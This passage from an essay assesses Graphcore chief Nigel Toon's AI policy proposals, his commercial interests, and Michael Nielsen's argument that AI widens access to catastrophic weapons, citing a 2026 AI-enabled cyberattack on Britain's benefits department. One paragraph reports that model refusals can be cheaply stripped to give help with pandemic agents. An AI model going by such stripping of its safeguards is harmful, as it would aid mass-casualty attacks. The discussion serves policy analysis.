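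He put more weight on independent AI institutes that work across borders. People had already suggested copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Toon wanted the institutes to also help set and maintain standards, as independent organisations do in medicine and aviation, where they investigate accidents too. The institutes would encourage new tools for testing AI systems, and he thought Britain would be a good place for one. He compared them to independent central banks, whose value depends on people trusting them.

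This is a better answer to the race, because if both companies have to pass the same tests, neither gains by skipping them. But Toon doesn't say whether an institute could stop a company from releasing a system that failed. He also wanted the technology industry to sponsor the institutes alongside governments, which is hard to reconcile with their independence. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because investigators can learn from a plane crash but might not survive an AI catastrophe to learn from it.

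His proposals on privacy are more modest. Byrne reports that Toon suggested a framework that governments could use to assess AI projects and make them safer, and that it would also aim to make users aware of the data they give away. Websites would explain their cookies better, and social media companies, search engines and shops would warn people more clearly about how they might use customers' data. Clearer warnings would probably do some good, but people who need a service tend to accept its terms regardless of the warnings, so companies would still have nearly as much data as before.

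Toon did not trust either AI companies or governments to write the rules. He told readers of the summit article to be "very wary of AI technology leaders" who ask for regulation. He argued that governments lack the skills to write good rules, so they may turn for help to the companies they mean to regulate, and those companies could end up with rules that keep new competitors out. He made a similar case in his podcast interview that month. UKTN summarised it as a warning about letting Big Tech shape regulation and said he believed the government wasn't equipped to rein in AI risks.

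### What Toon stood to gain

In the same podcast, Toon called Graphcore the "seller of the picks and shovels" of the AI revolution. Telling countries that their biggest existential risk is falling behind in AI comes close to a sales pitch for such a company. Graphcore had also lost a deal to supply Microsoft.

Toon also told UKTN that Nvidia had "almost a monopoly position" and that the market needed alternatives, of which Graphcore was one. In the article, he wanted the new institutes to ensure that smaller companies could compete fairly. He warned governments about companies that would shape the rules to their own advantage, but the rules he proposed would have helped Graphcore.

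Readers can still check for themselves whether officials know enough to write AI rules and whether large companies help to draft them, regardless of Toon's interest in selling chips. Some of his proposals might even have cost him money, since he wanted controls on AI developers, the kind of customer that bought Graphcore's processors. His interests matter more where he offers a judgement without much argument, as when he says in his book that AI is not going to run out of control. Readers then have to rely on his impartiality, and they should rely less on someone whose company gains if the public is relaxed about AI. They should be just as wary of an AI company whose chief executive warns of extinction and then asks for rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

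### Catastrophic weapons in more hands

The main objection to Toon's ordering of the dangers doesn't depend on AI takeover. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that people who find rogue AI implausible often make the mistake of dismissing existential risk altogether. He doesn't mention Toon, but his description of people who are used to humans controlling technology and find it hard to believe that this could end fits Toon.

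Nielsen starts from the fact that deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up both helpful and harmful discoveries. One of these might be a "recipe for ruin", a weapon cheap and simple enough for a small group to make and capable of killing most of humanity. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that one does.

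AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that these refusals will hold. Armies and some open-source developers will want models without such limits, and other people can strip the limits out. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that altering a freely available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

Suppose one person in ten million would kill as many people as possible if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill to make a suitable weapon, there is about one chance in 1,000 that any of them wants to kill on that scale. If AI gives the same ability to 100 million people, about ten of them will want to. Nielsen's example of such people is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and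 biological weapons. It killed dozens of people, far fewer than it hoped. But the arithmetic assumes that attackers lack only knowledge, and Aum's failures suggest that turning knowledge into a working weapon is also difficult.

Toon puts misuse first, but the misuses he discusses in the article and the interview are deepfakes, false information and intrusions on privacy. He doesn't mention weapons in either. Nielsen also doesn't accept that "misuse" is the right name for the problem. His argument depends on how much destructive power AI makes available, regardless of whether people or machines use it.

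Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. On 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected a cyberattack and took services offline. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham concluded AI was involved from the speed and nature of the attack. He didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, and the government named no suspect. Payments continued, and officials had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

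This was a serious crime, but far from a catastrophe. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had recently seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, and stressed that they exploited known weaknesses. It is encouraging that organisations can fix these, but the government admitted in January that it would miss its target of protecting all its own organisations from them by 2030. Richard Horne, the agency's head, expects AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026).

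Public evidence on biological misuse is thinner and consists mainly of warnings and tests of models. IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns Really 'Bad People' Will Exploit AI* (2026) reports that Gates fears AI-enabled biological attacks as well as major cyber disruption within a year, but his opinion isn't evidence that either will happen. The absence of an attack so far isn't very reassuring, because even if the chance of a catastrophic one were 1% each year, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years without one.

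Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will cope, as they usually have. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies that make genetic material can screen their orders, and defenders will have powerful AI too. He accepts that this will work for most problems in the short term, but he worries that AI could put new weapons within reach faster than institutions can respond, and that some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. He admits that such arguments rest partly on simple models and that the danger is uncertain. Even so, a modest chance of a weapon that could kill most people would be a stronger reason for action than anything on Toon's list.

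Toon's plan to control AI developers and the organisations that use AI would do little about someone running an altered model on their own computer. His institutes might do more, since they could test models for dangerous abilities before developers released them. Nielsen also wants safety work to build expertise outside the AI companies. But the institutes would need the power to block a release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
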